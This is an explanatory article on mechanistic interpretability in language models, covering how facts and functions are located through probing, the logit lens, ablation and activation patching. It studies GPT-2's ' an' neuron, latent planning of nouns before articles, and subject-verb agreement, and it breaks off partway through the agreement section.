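# Locating Specific Facts and Functions Inside Large Language Models: What Is Known and Where It Fails

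## What does it mean to locate a fact or a function inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model learned this fact in training rather than from a programmer writing it in. Developers design the training process, which adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Even small models have hundreds of millions of weights. Facts, rules of grammar and habits of phrasing all end up somewhere among them, with no labels to show where.

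Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a neural network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. A researcher can break the network into components and then look for the role of each, or can start with a concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun, and look for the components that correspond to it. Both approaches lead to claims about location, such as that a particular neuron promotes the word "an" or that a group of layers retrieves the locations of landmarks. These claims are harder to pin down than claims about anatomy, because a fact in a network may not have a single location and because "where is it?" can mean several different questions.

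### From tokens to logits

A good deal of the evidence about location comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because its weights are public and its layout is broadly the same as that of its successors. It is tiny next to current models, but like them it is a transformer, a stack of similar layers that process the text one after another.

The model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In GPT-2 a token often includes the space before it, so " an" and "an" are different tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, which is a list of numbers (1,280 in GPT-2 Large). The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt. The rest of the network works only with vectors, one per token position.

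At each position the embedding opens a running total, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the total so far and adds the result back in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for the token at position i in layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew out a consequence of all this adding: information that one layer puts into the stream stays there until another layer removes it. Something that layer 3 wrote may still be present in layer 30, whether or not any layer in between made use of it.

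Only attention heads carry information from one token position to another. GPT-2 Large has 20 in each layer. A head turns the stream at every position into a shorter vector. It then mixes the vectors from the current and earlier positions, in proportions it computes for each text, converts the mixture back to full length and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that which positions a head copies from is separate from what it copies, so a researcher can study one without the other. The model predicts the next token only from the last position. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", some head therefore has to bring information about the tower forward to "in" before the model can predict "Paris".

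MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for a whole layer:

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

This computation is easier to follow for a single neuron, one hidden unit of the layer. The neuron multiplies the incoming vector entry by entry with its input weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The total is high when the vector resembles the pattern in the input weights. An activation function σ (GELU in GPT-2) leaves high totals almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a second fixed vector, its output weights, by this number and adds the product to the residual stream. So a neuron acts as a pattern detector with one fixed output vector. Neurons in the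 same layer do not feed one another. Miller and Neo (2023) relied on this in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* when they tested a layer's neurons one at a time.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and takes its dot product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a token's score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final vector as the sum of the embedding, the output of every attention block and the output of every MLP layer. Leaving the rescaling aside, each logit is therefore also a sum, and a researcher can see how much each layer added to the logit for "Paris". This measures only direct contributions. A layer that adds nothing directly may still supply the input a later layer needs to make a large contribution,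 and these indirect effects cause most of the difficulty in locating anything.

### The size of the search

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, a residual stream 1,280 numbers wide and about 774 million parameters, according to a table in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). The inner width of its MLP layers defaults to four times the width of the stream, according to Modular's *Step 01*, a guide to the GPT-2 configuration. Each layer therefore has 5,120 neurons, and the whole model has 36 × 5,120 = 184,320 neurons and 720 attention heads. Testing each neuron alone on one prompt is tedious but feasible. Testing every pair would take about 17 billion runs, and a function may well need more than two neurons.

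Newer models have about twelve times as many neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-70B as having 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million in total, and Mistral-Large as having 88 layers of the same width, or about 2.5 million.

The count also assumes that neurons are the right units to count. GPT-2 Large has 144 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so their outputs must overlap there. The concepts may overlap too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as spread across neurons because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Sharkey and colleagues go further and hold that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers at all. Neurons and heads are still the usual starting point, if only because the architecture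 already defines them.

### Four meanings of "where"

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and is small enough to settle questions of location by inspection. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. In this one, an attention head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 detects the two words together at that position and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component of the network affects the completion. Where is the knowledge that "Prize" follows "Nobel Peace"?

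If the question is where the model stores the fact, the answer must be a set of weights, since only weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The obvious candidates are the neuron's input and output weights. But the neuron wouldn't receive "Nobel" without the head, so the head's weights are also part of the answer to some degree, as are the two embeddings. Even in a circuit of two parts, there is no clear boundary between the weights that store the fact and those that don't.

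In a single run, the model looks up the association at a particular layer and position, here layer 1 at the position of "Peace". The stored association has a layer but no position, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The best-known hypothesis about factual recall, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022, is about lookup. As Zhang and Nanda (2023) summarise it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, models recall a fact in the middle MLP layers while they process the last token of the subject, which is "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt. Showing that those layers also store the fact would take a separate argument, since a layer can take part in a lookup by relaying or amplifying what another layer supplied.

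Locating a fact can also mean finding where it can be read. In the toy circuit, "Nobel" becomes readable at the position of "Peace" after layer 0, and "Prize" becomes readable there after layer 1. If the network had thirty more layers, "Prize" would normally remain readable in all of them, because the stream keeps what is added to it. A fact is therefore usually readable across a wider region than where the lookup happens, extending into later layers.

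Finally, we can ask where a change alters the answer. Swapping either embedding would alter it, and so would silencing the head or the neuron. But an engineer could also add a large "Prize" vector to the stream after the last layer, and the model would then output "Prize" after any text, even though nothing about Nobel prizes was stored there. If changing a place changes the answer, that is good evidence that the place lies on the way to the output, but much weaker evidence about what the place contains.

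Researchers do not always say which of these four meanings they intend. "The fact is in layer 17" can have any of them, but the experiment behind such a claim usually tests only one or two.

### Necessary, sufficient, specific

Three criteria make the causal claims more exact. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if supplying its normal activity restores the behaviour in a run that otherwise lacks it. It is specific if these interventions do not change other behaviours. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) applies all three criteria to facts such as the capital of France. For this fact, specificity requires that the model still answer the same kind of question about Germany, and still give the capital of France when the question comes in a different format.

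None of these properties implies the others. In the Nobel circuit, breaking the head removes "Prize", so the head is necessary. It is not sufficient, because inserting only its proper output into a run on two random words does not restore "Prize". The neuron also needs "Peace", which the random text does not supply. The neuron passes both tests, but this does not show that it could have produced the answer alone. The activation that the researcher inserts comes from a run in which the head had already contributed, so it includes the result of everything upstream.

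Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general point with logic gates. If component C activates only when A and B are both active, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring just one does not bring it back. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and removing either has no effect because the other still activates C. In that case, a researcher who only removed each component in turn would conclude that neither A nor B takes part. Real transformers contain similar arrangements, including backup attention heads that become active when the usual head fails.

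A component can be necessary or sufficient for a behavior without being specific to it. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small is necessary for nearly everything; Neel Nanda, quoted by Miller and Neo, notes that removing it destroys the model's performance. The layer would pass a test of necessity for the capital of France, subject-verb agreement and the word "an", but it is not in any useful sense the location of these things. Tests of sufficiency have the same problem. If we copy the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer from one run into another, the second run will give the first run's answer, whatever it was. Because this intervention is sufficient for any answer, it does not locate a particular fact or function.

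### The basic tests

Probing begins with a labelled collection of texts, such as sentences with singular and with plural subjects. The researcher runs the model on each text, saves the activity at one layer and token position, and trains a small classifier to recover the label from that activity. If the classifier does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity contains the information. The method takes little enough compute to apply on a large scale. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed for more than 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But probing does not show that the model uses the information it finds, and Sharkey and colleagues say that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. This is because information can remain in the residual stream whether or not later components use it. While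 a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activity reflects that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that it states a location. A probe could find each of these at many layers, including layers after the last component that read it.

The logit lens needs no classifier. GPT-2 ends every run, as *VISIT* (2023) describes it, by normalising the top-layer vector, multiplying it by a decoding matrix and applying softmax. The logit lens applies this last step to the residual stream of a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and so produces a ranking of next tokens for each depth. Miller and Neo used it on a prompt about picking an apple, for which GPT-2 Large correctly predicts " an", and tracked the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" from layer to layer. Through the first 30 layers or so, the stream moved towards " a", the more common word. After the MLP of layer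 31, the difference jumped in favour of " an". Like a probe, the lens shows where someone can read off the answer. It uses the model's own decoding step, which is an advantage, but it shows only what is already in the form of a next-token prediction. If a layer contributes the information "this fruit begins with a vowel" in a form that later layers convert, that contribution may not appear in the lens's output.

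Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity either to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most components and may never occur in normal use. If the behaviour fails, the component was necessary, at least for the prompts tested. Of the basic tests, ablation comes closest to testing where a fact is stored, since zeroing a neuron's activation at every position has the same effect as deleting its output weights. But a component's activity in the Colosseum prompt may relate to the language, the landmark or the type of statement, and ablation damages all of these together, so we cannot tell from a wrong answer which one the model was missing.

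Activation patching replaces a component's activity with activity from another run instead of removing it, so the researcher can choose what to vary. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the researcher saves the activity of its components. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activity with its saved activity from the clean run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for each component, usually starting with whole layers and then testing heads or neurons within the layers that show an effect.

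The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", on a scale that the two unpatched runs fix:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the difference is +2 in the clean run, so the model favours "Paris", and −2 in the corrupted run, so it favours "Rome" by the same amount. If the difference after a patch is 0, the score is (0 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)) = 2/4 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means it changed nothing. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for its version of the measure. In this example, a patched difference of +3 would give 1.25, and −3 would give −0.25.

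A score of 0.5 means that the patch made the two cities equally likely, not that the component holds half of the fact. Scores for different components need not add up to 1. Two heads may each score 1 if either can deliver the answer by itself, or each score 0 if both are needed. A patching score can also disagree with the logit lens. Under the lens, layer 31 had appeared to be the source of nearly all the preference for " an", but when Miller and Neo patched that layer's MLP output into a run where the apple tree had become a lemon tree, the score was only 0.49. They were not sure why, but suggest that a later layer, still influenced by "lemon", may have shifted the preference back towards " a". If so, the two results are compatible, because the lens describes the residual stream at one depth, while patching measures the effect that remains at the output after all later layers have run.

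The direction of the patch determines which criterion it tests. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run, as above, tests sufficiency, and Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Noising copies corrupted activity into a clean run and tests necessity. The choice of the second prompt matters just as much. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence finds those that track the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds those that select which attribute of the landmark to report. Patching misses components that handle what the two prompts have in common. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that makes the answer a country, even if that component is indispensable.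 A result based on patching should therefore state the contrast between the prompts.

All these procedures examine one component, or one group that the researcher has picked in advance. Learned masks search for the group. Elhelo and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every MLP neuron and every attention head, and let an optimiser set the switches for one fact in one question format, say the capital of France as an open question. During the search each switch is a continuous value, which the method rounds to on or off, so that ordinary gradient-based training can adjust all of them together. The optimiser minimises a sum of four penalties:

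L = L_necessary + L_sufficient + L_specific + β · L_sparse

The necessity term is small when switching off the selected components lowers the probability of the right answer to chance, which is zero for an open question and 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four options. To test sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless placeholder letters and patch in the selected components' activity from the intact prompt. The sufficiency term penalises any gap between the resulting probability of "Paris" and the original one. The specificity term penalises side effects on other facts and other formats. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the selection small. The researchers use five paraphrases of each question for the search and two others for the evaluation, which guards against a mask that fits only one wording.

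Such subsets exist, at least for well-known facts. Elhelo and colleagues looked for the components behind countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Switching off the selected components reduced accuracy on the target fact and format by between 29% and 89%, depending on the format, while no other fact or format lost more than 8% on average. Patching the components into the corrupted prompt recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. The subsets also differed between formats, such as an open question and a multiple-choice question about the same fact. The procedure forbade overlap between the masks for one fact, but the researchers report that the masks were almost disjoint even without that rule.

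If this holds more generally, a question about where a fact is located must also specify how the model has to use it. A loss of 29%, at the lower end of those ranges, leaves most of the performance intact, so in some formats the model must be able to reach the answer through components outside the mask. Elhelo and colleagues caution that a subset which restores an answer need not encode the whole fact, and they leave open how many other subsets would pass the same tests.

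## What does the GPT-2 neuron for "an" do, and what does it leave unexplained?

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, even when that word is not the noun, as in "an apple" but "a red apple". A speaker usually has the next word in mind before saying the article. A language model produces one token at a time, so it scores " a" against " an" before the next word is in the text. It could favour " a", which is far more common, and then continue with a word that fits, or its activations at that position could already contain information about the next word.

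Joseph Miller and Clement Neo took up this puzzle at a 48-hour hackathon. Their entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, describes a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large as "largely responsible" for predicting " an". In their 2023 write-up, they call the neuron crucial for the token but say they still can't fully answer the question they started with.

### The apple and the lemon

The researchers first needed a prompt that would make GPT-2 predict " an", which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, where this prompt worked: "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gives " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. Without the pear sentence, other continuations, such as "picked up", are more likely.

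The corrupted prompt replaces "apple" with "lemon", which makes " a" the top prediction. Both prompts call for an article, so patching between them cannot find the components that determine that an article comes next.

The logit lens had shown the preference jumping towards " an" at the MLP of layer 31. When Miller and Neo patched one MLP layer at a time, layer 31 stood out again, and so did layer 0. The result for layer 0 probably has little to do with articles. They quote Nanda's best guess that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 acts as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers read the input tokens mostly from its output. On that view, restoring layer 0 at the position of the fruit more or less puts the word "apple" back. Patching the attention layers suggested that information about "apple" arrives at the position of "picked" around layer 26.

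They then patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, while patching the whole layer recovered 49%.

Restoring one neuron can score slightly higher than restoring its whole layer because a patching score measures a net effect. Suppose that the logit difference is +2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted one, a gap of 4. Restoring neuron 892 then raises the difference by 2.00, while restoring the entire layer raises it by 1.96, so the other 5,119 neurons together lower it by 0.04. In a reply to a comment, the authors conclude that the rest of the layer is entirely unhelpful. This is true of the neurons' combined effect, but some of them could still push quite strongly towards " an" while others push back towards " a".

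Neel Nanda, one of the hackathon's judges, had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before and was surprised that it worked so cleanly. In his feedback on *We Discovered An Neuron*, he found the patching results convincing, called the rest weaker evidence, and asked for a replication on other models. The judges rated the entry 4.4 for reproducibility and 2.8 for generality.

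In this case the patch tests sufficiency, and neuron 892 passes about halfway, on one pair of prompts.

Calling the neuron "crucial" also suggests that it is necessary. The hackathon notebook contained an ablation test, but Nanda objected that it reversed the sign of the neuron's activation instead of setting it to zero. GELU neurons almost never have strongly negative activations, so this change might make the model fail for reasons unrelated to " an". Miller and Neo say that patching only establishes the neuron's significance in this particular prompt, so they looked for broader evidence in the neuron's weights and its behaviour on a large body of text.

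### What the neuron writes

A neuron could shift the balance from " a" to " an" by raising the logit of " an" or lowering that of " a". It could also write a different vector, which a neuron in a later layer would convert into a preference for " an". The output weights help distinguish between these possibilities.

Miller and Neo call the measure they use congruence. It is the dot product of a neuron's output weights with the embedding of a token:

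congruence(n, t) = w_out(n) · e(t)

GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. If we ignore the final rescaling, a neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is therefore its activation multiplied by its congruence with that token. For example, if the congruence were 0.5, an activation of 10 would add 5 to the logit.

Neuron 892 is far more congruent with " an" than with comparison tokens such as " any" and " had", and no other neuron in GPT-2 Large is as congruent with " an". In effect, it adds the embedding of " an" to the residual stream. Its other highly congruent tokens are mostly variants of the same string ("An", " An" and "an" without a space), but they also include " Ancients". These tokens are similar in spelling far more than in meaning or use.

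One commenter objected that the dot product depends on the length of a neuron's output vector, which is fairly arbitrary. The objection is easiest to see with ReLU, a simpler activation function that sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and constant and halve its output weights, the neuron computes the same thing, but its congruence with every token halves. The commenter suggested cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions.

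The authors replied that the dot product is what affects the logits. If two neurons point in exactly the direction of " an", but one has output weights a hundred times larger, cosine similarity gives them the same score, although at the same activation one has a hundred times the effect. They acknowledged that the input side matters too, and suggested a version of congruence that accounts for the size of the input weights. The commenter noted that GPT-2 uses GELU, so the doubling and halving does change the computation.

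This dispute matters little for neuron 892, because patching measured the neuron's effect at its actual activation. The objection matters more when congruence is the only evidence. A neuron with a congruence of 1 and a typical activation of 2 contributes less than one with a congruence of 0.5 and a typical activation of 10, but a ranking by congruence would place the first neuron higher.

### Ten million tokens

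Neuroscope, an online tool built by Nanda, shows the 20 text excerpts on which each GPT-2 neuron is most active. In the excerpts for neuron 892, activation peaks on tokens that come just before " an". Nanda thought the hackathon summary undersold this finding, because saying that a neuron "encodes for" a word suggests that it is active when the model processes that word. He found a neuron that predicts the word much more interesting.

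Twenty extreme cases are weak evidence about ordinary behaviour, so Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They grouped the positions by the neuron's activation, in steps of 0.2, and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each group. The proportion rose with the activation, with some noise. Above an activation of about 10, " an" was almost always the top prediction.

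This result shows that the model usually predicts " an" when the neuron is highly active, but not how often the neuron is highly active when the model predicts " an". Several other neurons are fairly congruent with the token, and Miller and Neo suggest that the model may rely on those in some prompts. If so, high activity in neuron 892 would be a reliable sign of " an", but the model would not always need that neuron to predict the token.

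In the same test, " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text but was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times, so the model correctly ranked it first in at most one case in eight. The paper describes this as systematic under-prediction and suggests that smaller models lean on the higher frequency of " a". Some of the gap may not be a mistake. Where several nouns could follow, a model may reasonably give " a" 60% and " an" 20%, and " an" will then not come first even if those percentages are accurate. Still, GPT-2 Large rarely makes " an" its top prediction, so the apple prompt is unusual.

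### Neurons for other tokens

If researchers can tell from a neuron's output weights which token it promotes, they can search for such neurons without patching. Miller and Neo began by finding the most congruent neuron for each token and measuring its lead over the runner-up. One candidate, neuron 1921 of layer 28, was distinctively congruent with " though", but the relation between its activation and the model's predictions was much messier than for " an".

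The neuron promotes " however" as well as " though". When it was active and " however" was the top prediction, the plot counted the case as a failure. The neuron may therefore have a fairly regular function that its label describes badly. The label "the ' an' neuron" could be inaccurate in the same way, because neuron 892 also promotes other spellings. Neuron 892's plot may be cleaner because "An" and " An" are much rarer than " an" and because "an" without a space has a lower congruence.

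To find clearer cases, they kept only pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's most congruent match. They scored each pair by multiplying the neuron's lead over the next-best neuron by the token's lead over the next-best token. Neuron 4142 of layer 33, paired with "i", scored highest. In all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. One of the five was "an" without the space, paired with a different neuron, 4549 of layer 34.

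The five pairs were picked for their exclusiveness, so they do not show how well congruence works elsewhere. "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" says it is unknown whether congruence measures how much a neuron predicts a token. Several less congruent neurons could promote the token together, or attention heads could do so. A later layer could also cancel a neuron's contribution by writing the opposite vector. Some strange tokens ranked near the top for many neurons at once, which the paper tentatively attributes to the geometry of the embeddings.

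Newer models make such neurons harder to recognise. In GPT-2, a neuron compares the stream with one input pattern. Many recent models use gated neurons, which compare it with two. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the vector that one of these neurons adds to the stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

Swish, much like GELU, is a smooth function that turns negative inputs into small negative numbers. The neuron's activation is therefore positive when both dot products are positive or both are negative.

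Their example is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output weights closely match "again". When both dot products are positive, its strongest activations show no obvious pattern; the top one falls on "door". When both are negative, which happens about 17% of the time, the strongest activations often come where "again" is the next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once". In about 68% of cases the signs differ, so the activation is negative and the neuron pushes away from "again". A tool that lists only the largest positive activations, as Neuroscope does for GPT-2, would not have shown the connection with "again".

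Both of this neuron's input patterns point away from "again", so when the stream already contains the "again" direction, both dot products tend to be negative and the neuron adds more of that direction. Gerstner and Schütze therefore describe it as strengthening a prediction that already ranks highly. There are signs that neuron 892 works similarly.

### What feeds the neuron

In reply to another comment, Miller and Neo said they had briefly examined the input side of neuron 892. They took the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream after each layer, which indicates how closely the stream matches the pattern the neuron detects. The dot product changed little before layer 16 and grew from there. No single layer stood out as responsible for the growth, which is partly why they didn't investigate further.

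The resemblance then jumped after the MLP of layer 31, the neuron's own layer. A neuron's output can't affect its own activation within a run, so this jump doesn't explain why the neuron became active. The jump occurs because the neuron's input weights are also congruent with " an", though less so than its output weights. Because the neuron's output is so similar to the input it detects, "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" infers that it is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron.

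If that is right, some of the preference for " an" is already in the stream when the neuron responds, and the neuron amplifies it until " an" outweighs " a". The patching result fits this account, because the activation copied from the apple run already reflects whatever linked "apple" to the need for " an". We can say with some confidence that neuron 892 writes " an" to the stream. The choice between " a" and " an" happens earlier, across several layers, and neither the patch nor the weights explain how.

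Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied which attention heads activate neurons of this kind, which they call next-token neurons. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest congruence in each of the last five layers and ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through the model. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts that activated it most and shortened each one from the front for as long as the neuron retained at least 80% of its activation.

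The researchers measured how much a head contributes to a neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. They counted a head as active for a prompt when this score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. They were interested in heads that were active for between a quarter and three quarters of a neuron's prompts, since these might respond to one particular use of the word.

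One attention head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in text about rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and from another in text about identification or contact numbers, as in "passport number". So a single neuron can serve as the output for several contexts that different heads detect. Neuron 892, the neuron for " an", may well be another example, since " an" comes before so many different words.

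The researchers had GPT-4 describe what distinguished the prompts that activated a head, then predict from that description alone whether the head would be active on new prompts. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. The mean in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, so the typical description was only slightly better than a guess, though the best ones worked well. The low mean was partly due to GPT-4, which did badly on heads that respond to any repeated phrase, where the prompts have no particular words in common.

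Ablation gave modest support for the link between heads and tokens. When Neo and colleagues set a head's output to zero, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts. The difference was statistically clear in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, but the drop was small relative to the original probabilities, perhaps because other heads respond to the same contexts or backup heads take over. The dot product also misses indirect contributions, such as information about "apple" that an MLP layer converts before it reaches the neuron.

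### Is the noun there before the article?

In the apple prompt, the noun is already in the text, and attention only has to retrieve it. A clue such as "Someone who handles financial records is" makes the task harder, because the model has to come up with "accountant" before it has any reason to prefer "an". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt began with a completed example so that the model would continue with an article.

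All five models did well on "a". The two smallest, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", so they got every "an" wrong. Results on "an" improved steadily with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it. This fits Miller and Neo's finding that GPT-2 Large, which is also small, seldom ranked " an" first.

Even the small models often produced the intended noun when given the correct article, so their failure does not show that they could not find it. The larger models did so more than 80% of the time. When given the wrong article, some models still produced the intended noun in 30 to 40% of cases, even though the resulting phrase was ungrammatical. This suggests that in these cases the model had selected the noun independently of the article.

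For direct evidence, Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a very large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept, and can interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. At the last position before the article, the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant", which fed other features that promote "an".

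The researchers call this latent planning. They say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later and to produce a context that suits the word. Being able to read the word off the model's activity is not enough. After "The capital of Texas", the activity may contain "Austin", but the model would produce "is" next in any case, so this does not count as planning. For "an accountant" to count, the representation of the noun has to influence the choice of article.

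To test this influence, they automatically identified the features for the upcoming noun and changed their activations. Setting these activations to zero made the models worse on "an" examples they had previously got right, while multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on "an" examples they had got wrong. Zeroing random features occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them did not help. On "a" examples, neither change to the noun features had much effect, presumably because "a" is the default and doesn't need support from the noun.

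These results leave open a simpler explanation. The output vector of an "accountant" feature might happen to be congruent with "an" and so raise its logit directly, without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, including those that promote the article. In GPT-2 Large, too, something earlier in the model determines the word and a component near the output promotes the article, although the parts Hanna and Ameisen studied are learned features rather than neurons.

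The experiment also suggests why the middle-sized models sometimes fail. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models failed on an "an" example, far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded. In the 14-billion-parameter model, many were active in both cases, so its occasional failures need another explanation. The ability also seems quite narrow. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the models often had information about the required rhyme early on, but the researchers found little sign that this information affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

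### From the word to its sound

A representation of the coming noun is still not enough to choose between "a" and "an", because the model also needs information about the word's first sound. Spelling is an imperfect guide to that sound, as "an hour" and "a university" show, and models trained only on text get no audio. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found the relevant information in the token embeddings of three models of about one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

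They trained a linear classifier to separate words that take "a" from words that take "an", using only words whose first letter agrees with their sound. They then tested it on words whose first letter gives the wrong answer. It classified all 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. When they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a newly trained classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words. The distinction seems to lie along a single direction in each model.

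A model may not use a distinction that researchers can read from it, so Kim and Lee adapted a classic experiment in which children form the plural of an invented word such as "wug". They created artificial tokens with embeddings that resemble those of real words, and varied only the component along the sound direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a", followed by the artificial token. As Kim and Lee moved this component from the value typical of consonants to that of vowels, all three models shifted from "a" to "an". The models can't have memorised an article for a word absent from their training data, so this is good evidence for a general rule of some kind. But the artificial word is in the prompt, like "apple" in Miller and Neo's experiment, so the test does not show how a model chooses an article for a word it has yet to produce.

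To answer that question, they used ordinary Wikipedia sentences to train a linear map from the activity just before the article to the activity one position later, from which the model predicts the word after the article. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the word that actually followed the article about 90% of the time, much more often than for randomly chosen positions. They then carried the sound direction back through this map and changed the activity along the resulting direction before the model had chosen the article. At the most effective layers, this switched 84% to 90% of the choices between "a" and "an".

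Kim and Lee measured these percentages only on sentences where the model's top predictions were the correct article and the correct word after it, so the figures describe favourable, predictable cases. This may explain why models of one to three billion parameters do so well here, while Qwen-3 models of similar size never chose "an" for Hanna and Ameisen's clues. The flip rate in late layers would also be high if the direction Kim and Lee changed partly overlapped with the one that separates "a" from "an" in the output, so the flips alone do not prove that the change affects the article through the model's prediction of the noun.

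Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computations. Their results and those of Hanna and Ameisen make it likely that information about the coming word is present before the article and helps to select it, at least in capable models and for predictable words. Neither study examined GPT-2 Large, so it is unknown whether neuron 892 gets its input this way.

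## Where are grammatical distinctions such as singular and plural handled?

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that is still to come, but "is" or "are" depends on the subject, which is already in the text and may be several words back. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that gets this right must somehow use the fact that "keys" is plural when it predicts the verb.

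Researchers study this with minimal pairs, two pieces of text that differ in a single respect. The pair can be two continuations of one prompt ("The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is") or two prompts, one with "keys" and one with "key". The probability of "are" alone is hard to interpret, because it also depends on how likely any verb is at that point. Comparing it with the probability of "is" removes most of this problem. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, take the logarithm of the ratio and call it the agreement gap:

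G = log [ p(is | The key to the cabinet) / p(are | The key to the cabinet) ]

The gap should be positive for "key" and negative for "keys". In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the gap averages 3.48 in the right direction, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

A model passes a pair only if it gets both the singular and the plural prompt right. Early in training, the Pythia models favoured the singular verb whatever the subject was, so they scored close to zero on pairs, although they would have scored perfectly on singular subjects alone.

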